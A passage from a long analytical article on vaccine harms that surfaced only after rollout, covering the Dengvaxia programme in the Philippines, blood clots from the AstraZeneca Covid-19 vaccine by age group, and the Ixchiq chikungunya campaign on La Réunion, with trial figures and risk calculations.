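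The thresholds came from eight modelling groups, all of which assumed that the vaccine acted like a silent infection. Where at least 70% of children had had dengue by the age of nine, the models predicted 10–30% fewer hospital admissions over 30 years, but where only 10% had, they all predicted more. Where dengue is common, nearly everyone catches it at least twice, so vaccinating a never-infected child makes the dangerous second infection happen earlier but doesn't add one. Where dengue is rarer, many people would never have had a second infection, and vaccination in effect turns their first infection into a second.

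The Philippine health department began vaccinating in schools that same April, aiming to reach about a million children aged 9–10 in regions where dengue was common. By November 2017 about 830,000 had received at least one dose, by Sanofi's count. (WHO later gave a figure of 875,000.)

The programme only partly prioritised high-risk children. It chose regions where dengue was common, but the minimum age came from the safety scare about the youngest children and did not identify those most at risk. Within the chosen regions, health workers offered the vaccine to every child of the right age. In the trials, unvaccinated children who had already had dengue were 2.8 times as likely to develop severe dengue as those who had not. A blood test for past infection would therefore have identified high-risk children much better than selection by region.

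### Early objections

Scott Halstead, an American dengue researcher, had published work on antibody enhancement in the 1970s. Early in 2016 he and a colleague suggested giving the vaccine only to people who had already had dengue. In *Licensed Dengue Vaccine*, Halstead (2016) argued that the trials' headline results were misleading. Most children hospitalized in the placebo group were having a second infection, but he argued that most of those in the vaccine group had never had dengue before vaccination. Comparing the totals could therefore hide a rise in the second kind of case behind a large fall in the first. He wanted future trials to take blood from all or most participants before the first dose and report results separately for those who had and had not already had dengue.

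Halstead overreached on some points. He wrote that enhanced disease must be the reason the vaccine prevented only 31% of dengue illness in Mexico, where 47% of the trial's participants had never been infected. But López-Gatell, Alpuche-Aranda and colleagues (2016), in *Dengue vaccine*, point out that types 1 and 2 caused 95% of the Mexican infections, and that the vaccine worked least well against these types everywhere.

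Aguiar, Stollenwerk and Halstead (2016), in *The Impact of the Newly Licensed Dengue Vaccine in Endemic Countries*, challenged WHO's advisers with a model of Chiang Mai, a province of Thailand. In the model, vaccinating 4% of people aged 9–45 each year without testing them left hospital admissions more than 70% higher after five years than with no vaccine. Vaccinating only people who had already had dengue cut admissions by more than 40%. The first forecast now looks much too pessimistic. The model gave the vaccine no benefit in people who had had dengue twice or more, but the trials later showed a large overall fall in severe cases among children, most of whom had been infected before.

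WHO's modellers also assumed that the vaccine could prime never-infected children for severe disease, so the two sides disagreed less about biology than about whether to act on that assumption before anyone had confirmed it. The advisers gave more weight to the absence of visible harm in children over nine and to the cases the vaccine would prevent. Halstead thought that a harm the evidence already pointed to should be presumed real until disproved.

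López-Gatell and colleagues, who worked in Mexican public health, worried that harm from the vaccine might go unnoticed. Poorer countries had usually adopted vaccines after years of use in rich ones, where strong regulators had checked their safety, but this time they were going first. Ordinary monitoring looks for injuries that appear within weeks and don't resemble the disease, but here the injury would be dengue itself, perhaps years later. They also foresaw that explaining the risk to the public might put people off the vaccine, while concealing it could badly damage trust.

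### The reanalysis of November 2017

The other trial participants had not given blood before vaccination, but researchers had a sample from each child taken a month after the third dose. Vaccination itself produces dengue antibodies, so an ordinary test on those samples could not tell which children had been infected earlier. A new test could, because it looked for antibodies to the dengue virus's NS1 protein. The vaccine has the yellow fever version of that protein, so antibodies to the dengue version pointed to a dengue infection.

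Sanofi announced the results in November 2017. The table shows the five-year risks of vaccinated children aged 9–16 divided by the risks of unvaccinated children with the same history, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Before vaccination | Hospital admission for dengue | Severe dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Had already had dengue | 0.21 (0.14–0.31) | 0.16 (0.07–0.37) |
| Had never had dengue | 1.41 (0.74–2.68) | 2.44 (0.47–12.56) |

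The harm at these ages is uncertain, because both intervals in the bottom row include no effect. But with the younger children included, the increases were too large to put down to chance, at 1.75 times for admissions and 2.87 times for severe dengue. The illness in vaccinated, never-infected children also resembled that of unvaccinated children having a second infection, as the silent-infection theory predicts. WHO's *Q&A on dengue vaccine* gives the risk for never-infected children as about 4 severe cases per 1,000 over five years with the vaccine and 1.7 per 1,000 without it.

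### Eighteen prevented for each one caused

Flasche, Wilder-Smith and colleagues applied the trial results to the Philippine programme in *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* (2019). They assumed that 15% of the 830,000 children, or about 125,000, had never had dengue.

Take the risk of an unvaccinated, never-infected child as 1 unit. An unvaccinated child who has already had dengue then has a risk of 1.72 for hospital admission and 2.76 for severe dengue. The vaccine cuts these by 80% and 84%. In never-infected children it raises the risk by 44% for admission and 132% for severe dengue. For every 100 children vaccinated, the units of risk removed and added are

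admissions: 85 × 1.72 × 0.80 = 117 removed, 15 × 0.44 = 6.6 added

severe cases: 85 × 2.76 × 0.84 = 197 removed, 15 × 1.32 = 19.8 added

so the vaccine prevents about 18 admissions for each one it causes, and about 10 severe cases for each one it causes. Overall, it would cut severe cases among the vaccinated children by about 70% over five years. At the trials' rates, that means roughly 2,800 severe cases prevented and 290 caused, though Flasche and colleagues avoided absolute numbers because admission rates varied so much from place to place.

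The ratios depend heavily on how many children have already had dengue. The first two rows below come from Wilder-Smith and colleagues.

| Share who had already had dengue | Admissions prevented per one caused | Severe cases prevented per one caused |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (WHO's 2016 threshold) | 7 | 4 |
| 80% | 13 | 7 |
| 85% (assumed for the Philippines) | 18 | 10 |

By the same calculation, the vaccine prevents more severe cases than it causes wherever more than about 36% of children have had dengue. If each case caused counts as twice as bad as each case prevented, the threshold rises to about 53%. The share of children in the Philippine programme who had already had dengue was well above both thresholds.

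Its real benefit may have been smaller, because about half the children had received only one dose when the programme stopped. In *Effect of single-dose, live, attenuated dengue vaccine in children*, Ylade, Crisostomo and colleagues (2024) followed 2,996 children in Cebu, the last province to join, whose blood they had tested just before the campaign. Only 10.7% had never had dengue. A single dose cut hospital admissions for dengue by 70% over three years in children who had had it at least twice, but the study found no protection in those who had had it once, the group in most danger. Among children who had never had dengue, 4 of 182 vaccinated children and none of 138 unvaccinated children went to hospital with it. These numbers are very small, and the two groups may have differed in other ways because families chose whether to accept the vaccine.

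### Harm to children whom a test could have identified

Dengvaxia's harm, like its benefit, grew with the danger from dengue, whereas the net-benefit rule treats an intervention's harm as fixed. The vaccine could harm a never-infected child only if that child later caught dengue. In places with more dengue, the vaccine could hurt a smaller share of children, but the five-year risk for each of those children was, if anything, higher.

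WHO's advisers offered the partial answer that in such places the vaccine only made the dangerous infection happen earlier. Wilder-Smith and colleagues concede that the trials could neither confirm nor refute this, and that bringing forward a disease that can kill raises its own ethical problems.

Accepting the vaccine would still have been a good choice for a parent who did not know whether their child had had dengue. There was a 15% chance that the child was in the group the vaccine harmed, but even allowing for this, vaccination lowered the child's risk of severe dengue by about 3 in 1,000. Many accepted medical policies rest on the same reasoning. Rotavirus vaccine, for example, protects babies against severe diarrhoea but very occasionally causes a blockage of the bowel. Doctors give it because it prevents far more illness than it causes.

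Wilder-Smith and colleagues point to a difference between the two vaccines. Nobody can predict which baby will suffer a blocked bowel, but a blood test can identify most of the children whom the dengue vaccine puts at risk. Before vaccination, every baby has much the same small chance of harm and a larger chance of benefit. For Filipino children who had never been infected with dengue, the vaccine was likely to do more harm than good from the start, and the health department could have identified most of them. The programme looks good compared with no vaccination, but the 290 or so severe cases look avoidable compared with testing first, which would have made the campaign slower and more expensive.

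### Why watching the first group did not help

The first group could hardly have revealed this harm. The extra risk appeared only about two years after the first dose, when the programme had already ended, and it took the form of more cases of a disease that was already common. It applied to about one child in seven, while severe dengue was falling sharply in the others, so an official tracking severe dengue in the vaccinated regions would have concluded that the programme was working.

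Sanofi was enrolling 30,000 vaccinated people in three countries for five years of follow-up, but López-Gatell and colleagues had criticised the plan for lacking a credible comparison. They wanted to follow unvaccinated people as well, both with and without past dengue. Evidence on how the vaccine affected never-infected people came instead from stored blood and a better test for past infection, about 19 months after the school programme began. If the health department had waited for this evidence, some children would have caught severe dengue that the vaccine could have prevented, but far fewer never-infected children would have been vaccinated.

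### Blame and lost trust

The government suspended the programme after Sanofi's announcement, and parents and the media widely blamed the vaccine when vaccinated children fell ill or died of dengue. Flasche and colleagues' figures show how hard it was to tell whether the vaccine was responsible in any given case. Of every 100 vaccinated children who developed severe dengue within five years, about 51 would be previously infected children whom the vaccine had failed to protect, 21 would be never-infected children who would have fallen ill anyway, and 28 would be children in whom the vaccine had caused the severe illness. All 100 would have the same symptoms and need the same treatment. A much larger number of children would avoid severe dengue because of the vaccine, without knowing it.

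WHO's *Safety of dengue vaccine in the Philippines* (2018) describes an early review of 14 deaths. Three children had died of dengue shock. Six deaths had another diagnosis and were connected to the vaccine only by timing, three were coincidental, and reviewers could not classify the other two. WHO's safety committee concluded that nobody could tell whether the vaccine had caused an individual case of dengue or failed to prevent it.

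In early 2019 the Philippine drug regulator revoked the vaccine's licence, and government prosecutors recommended charging former health officials and Sanofi staff with reckless imprudence resulting in homicide. To prove those charges, prosecutors needed to establish that the vaccine had killed particular children. Statistics can show that a programme probably caused some deaths and prevented about ten times as many, but they can't establish that it caused any one child's death.

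The scare also damaged trust in other vaccines. Surveys by the Vaccine Confidence Project, a research group in London, found that the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines were important fell from 93% in 2015 to 32% in 2018. The share who strongly agreed that vaccines were safe fell from 82% to 21%. The surveys had no comparison group, so other causes may have contributed, but few other events in those years could explain such a large fall. The 18-to-1 ratio doesn't include this harm. If the scare led even a small share of parents to refuse measles vaccine, the resulting deaths could have offset much of the dengue programme's benefit.

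### Testing first

In April 2018 WHO's advisers considered two ways to keep using the vaccine. Countries could vaccinate everyone in places where more than 80% of the age group had had dengue, or test each person and vaccinate only those who had been infected. The advisers preferred testing, and WHO adopted that position in September.

Testing for past infection reduces the harm but does not eliminate it. The NS1 test correctly identified about 95% of people who had had dengue and 69% of those who had not. A screening test with the same error rates would have cleared about 39,000 of the 125,000 never-infected Filipino children for vaccination and turned away 5% of the previously infected children. The vaccine would then have prevented about 30 severe cases for each one it caused, up from 10. Testing also requires a blood sample from every child, which adds delay and cost, and when WHO's advisers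 made their recommendation, no rapid test was accurate enough for screening.

Few countries took up the vaccine on these terms. Sanofi has since stopped making it, citing limited demand, according to *Efficacy, Immunogenicity, Safety, and Evidence Independence of CYD-TDV and TAK-003 Dengue Vaccines* (Sanchez-Guanilo, Contreras and Arce-Huamani, 2026).

A second vaccine, Qdenga, made by the Japanese company Takeda, has taken its place. WHO's *Vaccines and immunization* (2025) recommends it for children aged 6–16 in places with a lot of dengue, again choosing by age and place without testing individuals. In Qdenga's main trial, never-infected children who got the vaccine went to hospital with type 3 dengue somewhat more often than those who didn't, but there were too few cases to draw a conclusion. *Safety of a tetravalent live dengue virus vaccine in children*, a 2026 study, found that children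 who made antibodies to only one type after vaccination were more likely to have enhanced disease later. It warns that Qdenga's protection also comes mainly from one of its four components, type 2. Qdenga has a good record in children who have already had dengue, but that record does not show whether the vaccine is safe for those who have not.

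## The AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccine and a harm concentrated in younger people

The dengue vaccine's harm took years to appear and then looked like ordinary dengue. The Covid-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca and the University of Oxford caused a rare and distinctive kind of blood clot, usually within about two weeks of vaccination. Even so, Britain had given about 11 million doses, mainly to older people, by the time its drug regulator had received five reports of the most recognisable form.

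Countries vaccinated older people first mainly because doses were scarce and older people were most likely to die of Covid-19. Dooling, Marin and colleagues (2021) report in *The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices’ Updated Interim Recommendation* that by 20 December 2020 Covid-19 had killed 719 of every 100,000 Americans aged 75 and over, compared with 188 at ages 65–74. Nobody chose this order to test the vaccines' safety, and nobody yet suspected a clotting problem. Several European countries then departed from the order for the AstraZeneca vaccine alone, because they doubted that it worked in older people. Since these decisions had nothing to do with clotting, they created a natural experiment on what vaccinating older people first reveals about a vaccine's harms. The experiment was rough, because the countries also differed in how quickly their doctors recognised the problem.

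### Clots with low platelets

The vaccine uses a harmless virus to carry the gene for a coronavirus protein into the body's cells. In a few people, the immune system responds with antibodies against platelet factor 4, a protein released by platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot. The antibodies activate the platelets, which form clots in unusual places, such as the veins that drain the brain. The clots use up platelets, so the patient may also bleed. Doctors call this condition vaccine-induced immune thrombotic thrombocytopenia, or VITT.

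Medical Xpress' *Research deepens understanding of rare vaccine-induced blood clotting condition* (2021) reports on the first 220 definite or probable British cases. The patients' median age was 48, and 22% died.

The trials were too small to reveal a reaction as rare as VITT, as Prieto-Alhambra, Jodicke and colleagues note in *Covid-19 vaccines* (2024), an expert report for Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic. About 12,000 people received at least one dose of the AstraZeneca vaccine in the trials that supported its approval. If the vaccine causes VITT in 2 of every 100,000 people, there was only about a 21% chance that the trials would include even one case.

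### Six cases in Norway

Norway began using the vaccine in the second week of February 2021 and gave it mainly to health workers under 65. Wiedmann, Skattør and colleagues (2021), in *Vaccine Induced Immune Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia*, report that 132,488 people received a first dose over five weeks. Of these, 68% were aged 30 to 59 and 77% were women. Six recipients, all previously healthy, developed VITT. Five had clots in the veins of the brain together with bleeding, and four of them died. The first, a 34-year-old woman, died before anyone had recognised the condition.

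The team saw all five brain cases within two weeks, and the authorities halted the vaccine on 11 March. Six cases in 132,488 people is a rate of about 1 in 22,000, or 4.5 per 100,000.

Britain had started using the same vaccine on 4 January. Its advisers were also looking at the problem by 17 March, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Extracts of the minutes of the Commission on Human Medicines 11th meeting* (2025). But they had five reports from 11 million doses, while Norway had six cases from about an eightieth as many doses.

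The difference in age explains part of this. The Winton Centre's *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021) used British reports up to 31 March to estimate the rate of these clots in each age group. (The centre, at the University of Cambridge, studied how to explain risks to the public.) For people in their sixties, the estimate was 0.2 per 100,000. If Norway had given its 132,488 doses to people of that age, the expected number of cases would have been

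132,488 × 0.2 / 100,000 ≈ 0.3

and there would have been about a three in four chance of no cases at all. To expect six, Norway would have had to vaccinate three million people in their sixties, more than half its entire population.

Age can't explain the whole gap. Even if every Norwegian recipient had been in their twenties, the British estimate for that age group, 1.1 per 100,000, would have predicted only 1.5 cases, and the chance of six or more would have been about 1 in 240. The British estimates were almost certainly too low, because most doctors had not yet heard of the condition and were not reporting it. *First-dose ChAdOx1 and BNT162b2 COVID-19 vaccines and thrombocytopenic, thromboembolic and hemorrhagic events* (Simpson, Shi and colleagues, 2021) gives the British total as 209 reports by 21 April, after 22 million first doses. Doses had doubled in about five weeks, while reports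 had risen roughly fortyfold, though the earlier count covered only clots in the brain. Younger people were also becoming eligible in those weeks, which would have raised the count.

British regulators later put the rate at roughly 2 per 100,000 first doses in people under 50 and roughly 1 per 100,000 in older people. By those figures, the harm was about twice as common in younger people, not five times. Norway would have had two or three cases on average, so its higher count also reflected bad luck. An older group of the same size would have had one or two on average, with about a one in four chance of none.

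A fatal brain haemorrhage in a healthy 34-year-old is shocking, and doctors look for a cause. One or two cases among 80-year-olds might have gone unnoticed, because brain haemorrhage is a common cause of death at that age.

### Germany's reversal

Germany gave the vaccine to younger people first because of doubts about its benefit for older people. On 28 January 2021 its vaccine committee recommended it only for people aged 18 to 64. The committee had usable trial results for only about 660 people over 64, of whom one in the vaccinated group and one in the comparison group had caught Covid-19. On 4 March, after British data had shown good protection in older people, the committee extended the recommendation to all adults.

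Reports of brain clots in younger recipients then led Germany to suspend the vaccine on 15 March and resume it a few days later. By the end of the month there were 31 reports from 2.7 million doses, nearly all in women under 60. On 30 March Germany restricted the vaccine mainly to people aged 60 and over, although younger people could still have it after talking to their doctor. About nine weeks earlier, Germany had advised against the vaccine for older people. France made a similar reversal.

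Germany's first decision is harder to defend. Older people were so likely to die of Covid-19 that even a weak vaccine would probably have been worth giving them, and Germany did not have enough of the other vaccines to protect them all at once. Its caution about efficacy delayed their protection and exposed younger people to a harm nobody yet knew about. But it also helped to reveal that harm after 2.7 million doses, whereas in Britain it emerged only after many more.

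### How ordinary clots hide extra ones

The evidence from Scotland is more direct because Simpson and colleagues could link the health records of nearly the whole population. By 14 April 2021, about 1.7 million Scots had received a first dose of the AstraZeneca vaccine. The researchers compared the number of clots in veins after vaccination with the number expected from rates before vaccination began.

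| Age | People given a first dose | Vein clots expected | Vein clots observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–39 | 181,635 | 11 | 30 |
| 40–59 | 740,800 | 107 | 178 |
| 60–79 | 606,854 | 423 | 439 |
| 80 and over | 178,673 | 275 | 246 |

Scotland recorded 90 more clots than expected among people under 60 and 14 fewer than expected among people aged 60 and over. If it had vaccinated only the older group, its records would have suggested that the vaccine did not cause clots.

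Finding no excess of clots in older people would have been weak evidence of safety, because clots are so common at that age. Among people aged 40–59, the excess was about 10 per 100,000. The same excess at ages 60–79 would have meant about 58 extra cases, which is within the study's 95% interval for that group (45 fewer than expected to 75 more). Among people under 40, just 19 extra cases nearly tripled the total.

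The excess in younger people is too large to be explained by VITT alone, which affected only about 2 in 100,000 of them. Most people under 60 who had the vaccine early either had a health problem or worked in health or social care. Those with health problems were probably already more prone to clots than the population as a whole, which was the basis for the expected numbers. Simpson and colleagues warn that they could do little matching in this analysis. In their better-matched comparison, vaccinated people of all ages together were no more likely than unvaccinated people to have a clot in a vein.

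Vaccinating older people did reveal a different harm. The vaccine was linked to a disorder in which the immune system destroys platelets, with about 1.1 cases per 100,000 doses, and the typical patient was 69.

### The deaths in Norwegian nursing homes

Vaccinating frail people first can also raise false alarms. Norway began its vaccination programme on 27 December 2020 by giving the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine to nursing home residents. By mid-January its drug regulator had received 23 reports of deaths soon after vaccination. Officials said that common side effects such as fever and nausea might have contributed to the deaths of some very frail patients, and news media around the world reported the story. The number of reports soon reached 33.

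About 400 people die every week in Norwegian nursing homes and other long-term care, or a little over 1% of the roughly 35,000 nursing home residents. By mid-February, about 29,400 residents had received the vaccine. If it had no effect on their risk of dying, around 300 would have died within a week of the first dose. The true number is probably somewhat lower, because staff would not usually vaccinate someone who was already dying. Doctors had reported 100 deaths by then, so they were passing on only the cases they found suspicious.

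The number of reports therefore could not show whether the vaccine had raised the death rate. WHO's vaccine safety committee reviewed the reports in late January and found them in line with the deaths expected among frail old people.

The vaccine may have harmed some people. A group of Norwegian doctors led by Torgeir Bruun Wyller, a geriatrician, examined the first 100 reported deaths one by one. They judged a link with the vaccine probable in 10 cases, possible in 26 and unlikely in 59, and could not classify the other five. Most of the patients had little time left to live, and no test could confirm the doctors' judgements.

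If the vaccine did hasten those 10 deaths, the rate was about 34 per 100,000 residents, far higher than the rate of VITT at any age. But Covid-19 had killed more than 200 nursing home residents in Norway during 2020, or over 570 per 100,000, despite strict controls on visitors, so vaccination was still clearly worthwhile for most residents. Somebody expected to live only a few weeks would gain almost nothing to outweigh a fever, and Norway's health authorities advised doctors to decide case by case for the frailest residents, the same kind of people Talbot had worried about in US care homes.

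### Benefit and harm by age

By early April the case for the AstraZeneca vaccine clearly depended on age. The Winton Centre compared the clots the vaccine might cause with the intensive-care admissions it would prevent over 16 weeks, at three levels of exposure to the virus. It assumed that the vaccine prevented 80% of those admissions. At low exposure, as in Britain that March, 2 people in every 10,000 caught the virus each day. The rate was 6 in 10,000 at medium exposure, as in February, and 20 in 10,000 at high exposure, as at the winter peak.

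| Age | Clots caused | Admissions prevented, low exposure | Medium exposure | High exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 30–39 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 24.9 |
| 40–49 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 51.5 |
| 50–59 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 31.0 | 95.6 |
| 60–69 | 0.2 | 14.1 | 41.3 | 127.7 |
| 70–79 | 0.2 | 9.1 | 26.7 | not given |

*All figures per 100,000 people vaccinated.*

At low exposure to the virus, the number of clots the vaccine caused among people in their twenties was slightly higher than the number of admissions it prevented. Among people in their sixties, it prevented about 70 admissions for each clot it caused. Most of this difference is due to the benefit, which was about 18 times as large in the older group, while the estimated harm was about a fifth as large. Even if clots had been equally common at every age, the case for the vaccine would have been weakest for young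 adults.

The numbers understate the benefit because they count only admissions to intensive care, leaving out other hospital stays, long Covid and the protection of other people. This measure probably also explains the apparent dip after 70, since doctors are less likely to send very old patients to intensive care. The numbers also cover only 16 weeks, but a person runs the risk of a clot once, while the protection continues. At a steady low exposure, the benefit to people in their twenties would have equalled the harm after 22 weeks.

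The clot figures are less certain than they look, because the centre smoothed the raw reports into a regular curve by age and those reports missed many cases. At the later estimate of about 2 per 100,000 for everyone under 50, the benefits of vaccination at low exposure would still outweigh the harms for people in their thirties, but only narrowly.

Most young Britons could also expect a different vaccine that did not cause these clots, so they had to decide whether to wait for it. Waiting makes sense as long as the admissions risked in the meantime are fewer than the clots avoided. Based on the table, the longest wait that makes sense at low exposure is about 22 weeks for people in their twenties, about five weeks for people in their thirties and less than two days for people in their sixties. At the winter peak, the limit was about two and a half weeks even for people in their twenties.

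### The age limits and their critics

On 7 April 2021 JCVI (2021) advised that healthy adults under 30 should preferably have a different vaccine, if one was available. It said that the benefits of prompt vaccination far outweighed the risks for everyone aged 30 and over, and for younger people whose health put them at high risk from Covid-19. It advised people of any age who had already had one dose to have the second, because no cases had been reported after a second dose. The committee described only a possible trend towards more cases at younger ages. A month later it raised the age limit to 40.

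The European Medicines Agency set no age limit, leaving national authorities to decide based on their own infection rates and vaccine supplies. Denmark dropped the vaccine altogether in April, and Norway in May. Norway's public health institute argued that so few Norwegians were dying of Covid-19 that the vaccine posed a greater risk of death than the disease did, particularly to younger people. That reasoning is sound for a country with little infection and other vaccines on the way, but it would have been badly wrong in Britain that January.

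An age limit based on low exposure can also become outdated when an outbreak begins. Australia had hardly any Covid-19 when its advisers recommended an alternative to AstraZeneca's vaccine for people under 50, and in June they raised the age to 60. Supplies of the alternative were short, and the Delta variant was soon spreading through Sydney. Scott Morrison, the prime minister, publicly pressed the advisers to reconsider. In late July the advisers urged all adults in the city to strongly consider any vaccine they could get, including AstraZeneca's. The advisers had been right about the clots, but people who had followed their advice and waited were now unprotected.

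Some defenders of the vaccine argued that Covid-19 causes more clots than vaccination does, and the University of Liverpool's *Comprehensive review sheds light on rare blood clotting syndrome* reports that a large British research project confirmed this. But the comparison is between people who have caught the virus and people who have had the vaccine. At the low exposure in the Winton Centre's figures, only about 2% of people would catch the virus in 16 weeks, so the risk from infection has to be multiplied by 0.02 before comparing it with the risk from the vaccine. The comparison is also irrelevant to anyone who could soon get a vaccine without the clotting risk.

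The age limit does not seem to have frightened people in Britain away from vaccination on any large scale, though this was a reasonable fear after the dengue scare had done so in the Philippines. By July 2021 almost 87% of adults in England had received at least one dose of a Covid-19 vaccine, although uptake was lower in poorer areas and in some ethnic minority communities. The government had an alternative vaccine to offer and told people about the clots while the programme was still running, neither of which was true in the Philippines.

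People injured by the vaccine and bereaved families have complained that the public learned too little about the risks. In evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), they asked for clear, accurate and timely information, and for better recording of suspected reactions through the Yellow Card scheme, Britain's passive reporting system. Young people who had the vaccine in February or March 2021 could not weigh a risk that nobody had told them about. Regulators did not know how large the risk was either, but Norway and Denmark had both stopped using the vaccine nearly four weeks before Britain set its first age limit.

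### What the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an independent public inquiry chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its *Vaccines and therapeutics (Module 4) Report* in April 2026. In her *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, Hallett calls the vaccines one of the success stories of the pandemic, citing an estimate that they saved almost 450,000 lives in England and more than 25,000 in Scotland by March 2023. She found that the vaccines had gone through rigorous trials and that safety concerns had been "identified quickly and monitored".

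Britain responded to the clots fairly quickly, setting an age limit 13 weeks after it gave the first dose outside a trial on 4 January 2021. But about 20 million people had received the vaccine by then, and much of the early warning came from countries that had used far less of it. Most of the 20 million were old enough that the vaccine's benefits far outweighed the risk of VITT, so an earlier warning would have changed the advice for only a small minority.

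Hallett recommends that regulators have access to up-to-date patient records from across the UK, so that they can check new vaccines more quickly and thoroughly. The Scottish study shows the value of such records, but the ones it used contained only six cases of clots in the brain's veins after either of the two vaccines in use, too few for Simpson and colleagues to analyse. A few alert specialists may detect a very rare harm more quickly, as they did in Norway.

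Hallett was much more critical of the Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme, through which the government pays a single sum of £120,000 to people severely injured by vaccines and to the families of those who died. According to the Morning Star's *Britain must be better prepared for another pandemic, inquiry warns* (2026), only people judged at least 60% disabled qualify, and Hallett wants that threshold scrapped and the maximum raised to at least £200,000. Leigh Day's *Covid Inquiry calls for reform of Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme* (2026) adds that she recommends yearly increases with inflation and several levels of payment based on the severity of the injury. Leigh Day, a law firm representing 48 people suing over the AstraZeneca vaccine, welcomed the findings as a watershed.

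The government published its response on 16 October 2026. Ministers promised to reform the scheme, according to Cedar News' *Covid vaccine compensation scheme set for overhaul after Inquiry criticism* (2026).

Hallett argues for better compensation because the state asked people to be vaccinated partly to protect others. That argument is strongest for the youngest recipients. A 75-year-old vaccinated in early 2021 accepted a tiny risk for a large benefit to herself, but a healthy 25-year-old stood to gain very little personally once infections had fallen. Most people that age who were offered the vaccine in the first phase were care workers, unpaid carers or people living with someone whose immune system was weak, and the JCVI had given them priority partly to keep them from infecting the people around them.

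## The chikungunya vaccine and a harm concentrated in the first group

The first chikungunya vaccine was most dangerous for the people who were offered it first, unlike the AstraZeneca vaccine, whose clots were more common in younger people, most of whom were vaccinated late. In April 2025, health authorities on La Réunion, a French island in the Indian Ocean, began offering the chikungunya vaccine to people aged 65 and over with other illnesses, because the disease was most likely to kill them. They stopped less than three weeks later, after the vaccine had made several of those people seriously ill and very probably killed one.

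Mosquitoes spread chikungunya, a virus that causes fever and severe joint pain. Most people feel better within two weeks, but *Age-specific chikungunya outbreak response immunisation strategies in Brazil* reports that nearly half have lasting problems such as joint pain, sometimes for years. About 3 in 1,000 infected people die. Tran, Gervais and colleagues (2026) report in *Autoantibodies neutralizing type I interferons underlie a third of cases* that people over 60 are about 20 times as likely as younger people to need hospital treatment for a severe infection. Simone and Lienert (2025) note in *Post-authorisation experience and reported adverse events* that people aged 65 and over accounted for 146 of the 340 hospital patients on La Réunion and 36 of the 55 with organ failure.

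Ixchiq, made by the French company Valneva, is a single-dose vaccine containing a live, weakened chikungunya virus. The virus multiplies briefly in the body, which then makes antibodies. The FDA licensed the vaccine in November 2023 through accelerated approval, with antibody levels as the surrogate endpoint. Four weeks after the injection, 263 of 266 people tested had levels that researchers consider protective. No trial had measured whether the vaccine prevented illness.

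### Six reports from older men

Researchers tracked safety in 3,082 people who received the vaccine in the main trial. Hills, Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance for adverse events following use of live attenuated chikungunya vaccine*, report that 287 of them were aged 65–74 and 59 were 75 or over. Only five were 85 or over. The investigators linked two serious reactions to the vaccine: severe muscle pain in a 58-year-old woman, and an irregular heartbeat and very low sodium in a 66-year-old man.

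The trial data also contained a possible warning sign for older people. In the FDA's review, 3.5% of participants aged 65 and over had a serious medical event of any kind, compared with 1.2% of younger participants. The difference was easy to discount because older people generally fall seriously ill more often. A later analysis of three trials also found no important difference in safety by age.

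Americans then began taking the vaccine before travelling. Passive reporting identified serious events in six people vaccinated in 2024, all men aged 65 or over, which began three to five days after the dose. Three had confusion or other signs of disturbed brain function, one had meningitis, one had a heart rhythm problem with a suspected small heart attack, and one had a prolonged drop in blood pressure. Most had several long-standing illnesses. Specialists thought a link with the vaccine was plausible in all six cases, and laboratory tests supported it in two.

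Sales data show 13,891 doses, 52.7% of them going to people aged 65 and over. Six events in the about 7,320 doses for that group is a rate of 82 per 100,000 (95% confidence interval 30 to 180). If age made no difference, the probability of all six events occurring in that group would be about 2%.

### Could the trial have found it?

De Sá, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Post-licensure Safety of the Live-Attenuated Chikungunya Vaccine in Older Adults*, calculated how likely the trial was to include even one such event among its 346 older participants. If each person's risk is 82 per 100,000, the chance is

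1 − (1 − 0.00082)^346 ≈ 25%

For the 59 participants aged 75 and over, it was about 5%. To have a 95% chance of seeing one event, the trial would have needed n older participants, where

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.00082) ≈ 3,650

That is more than the trial's total number of vaccine recipients, and over ten times the number of older recipients. The rule of three gives almost the same answer, since 3 divided by 0.00082 is about 3,660.

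The 25% is a rough figure, ranging from 10% to 46% across the confidence interval for the US rate. That rate comes from passive reports, so it may be too low. On the other hand, trial volunteers were healthier than the travellers who fell ill. The 66-year-old man with the irregular heartbeat may well have been the one event the trial detected, but nobody could have recognised a pattern from a single case.

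### The campaign on La Réunion

The island's epidemic began in August 2024. By late April 2025, laboratories had confirmed more than 44,000 cases since the start of the year, and doctors had seen over 160,000 suspected cases, in a population of about 870,000. The authorities put older people first because age had been strongly linked to death in the island's 2006 epidemic (Mosnier, Jaffar-Bandjee and colleagues, 2025, *Fatal Adverse Event After VLA1553 Chikungunya Vaccination in an Elderly Patient*). The campaign began on 7 April for people aged 65 and over who had other illnesses and had never had chikungunya (ANSM, the French medicines regulator, 2025, *Campagne vaccinale contre le chikungunya*).

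By 25 April, 6,418 adults had received the vaccine, about 4,500 of them aged 65 or over and about 1,000 over 80. One was an 84-year-old man who lived alone and managed well despite diabetes and heart disease. Three days after the injection he became feverish and weak, with joint pain. He grew confused, his kidneys failed, and he died two weeks after the vaccination. Doctors found chikungunya virus in his blood and spinal fluid. Genetic sequencing matched it to the vaccine strain, which lacks a stretch of genetic code found in the wild virus. Without sequencing, they could easily have concluded that a mosquito had infected him, because the island was in the middle of an epidemic.

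On 26 April the authorities stopped vaccinating people aged 65 and over. By 22 May, ANSM had received 43 reports of side effects across France, 18 of them serious, and most came from La Réunion. Three older people had died. The regulator judged that the vaccine very likely played a role in the 84-year-old's death and could not establish a link in the other two.

The campaign went ahead although US authorities had warned about the six American cases in February. The French decision followed the net-benefit rule if the vaccine's harm was small and did not depend on age. There was already reason to doubt this, because the yellow fever vaccine, another live virus, was known to cause more serious reactions in older people. The early halt limited the damage. The island had about 180,000 people at increased risk of severe chikungunya, and the campaign had reached fewer than 4% of that number.

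### A weakness that may explain both risks

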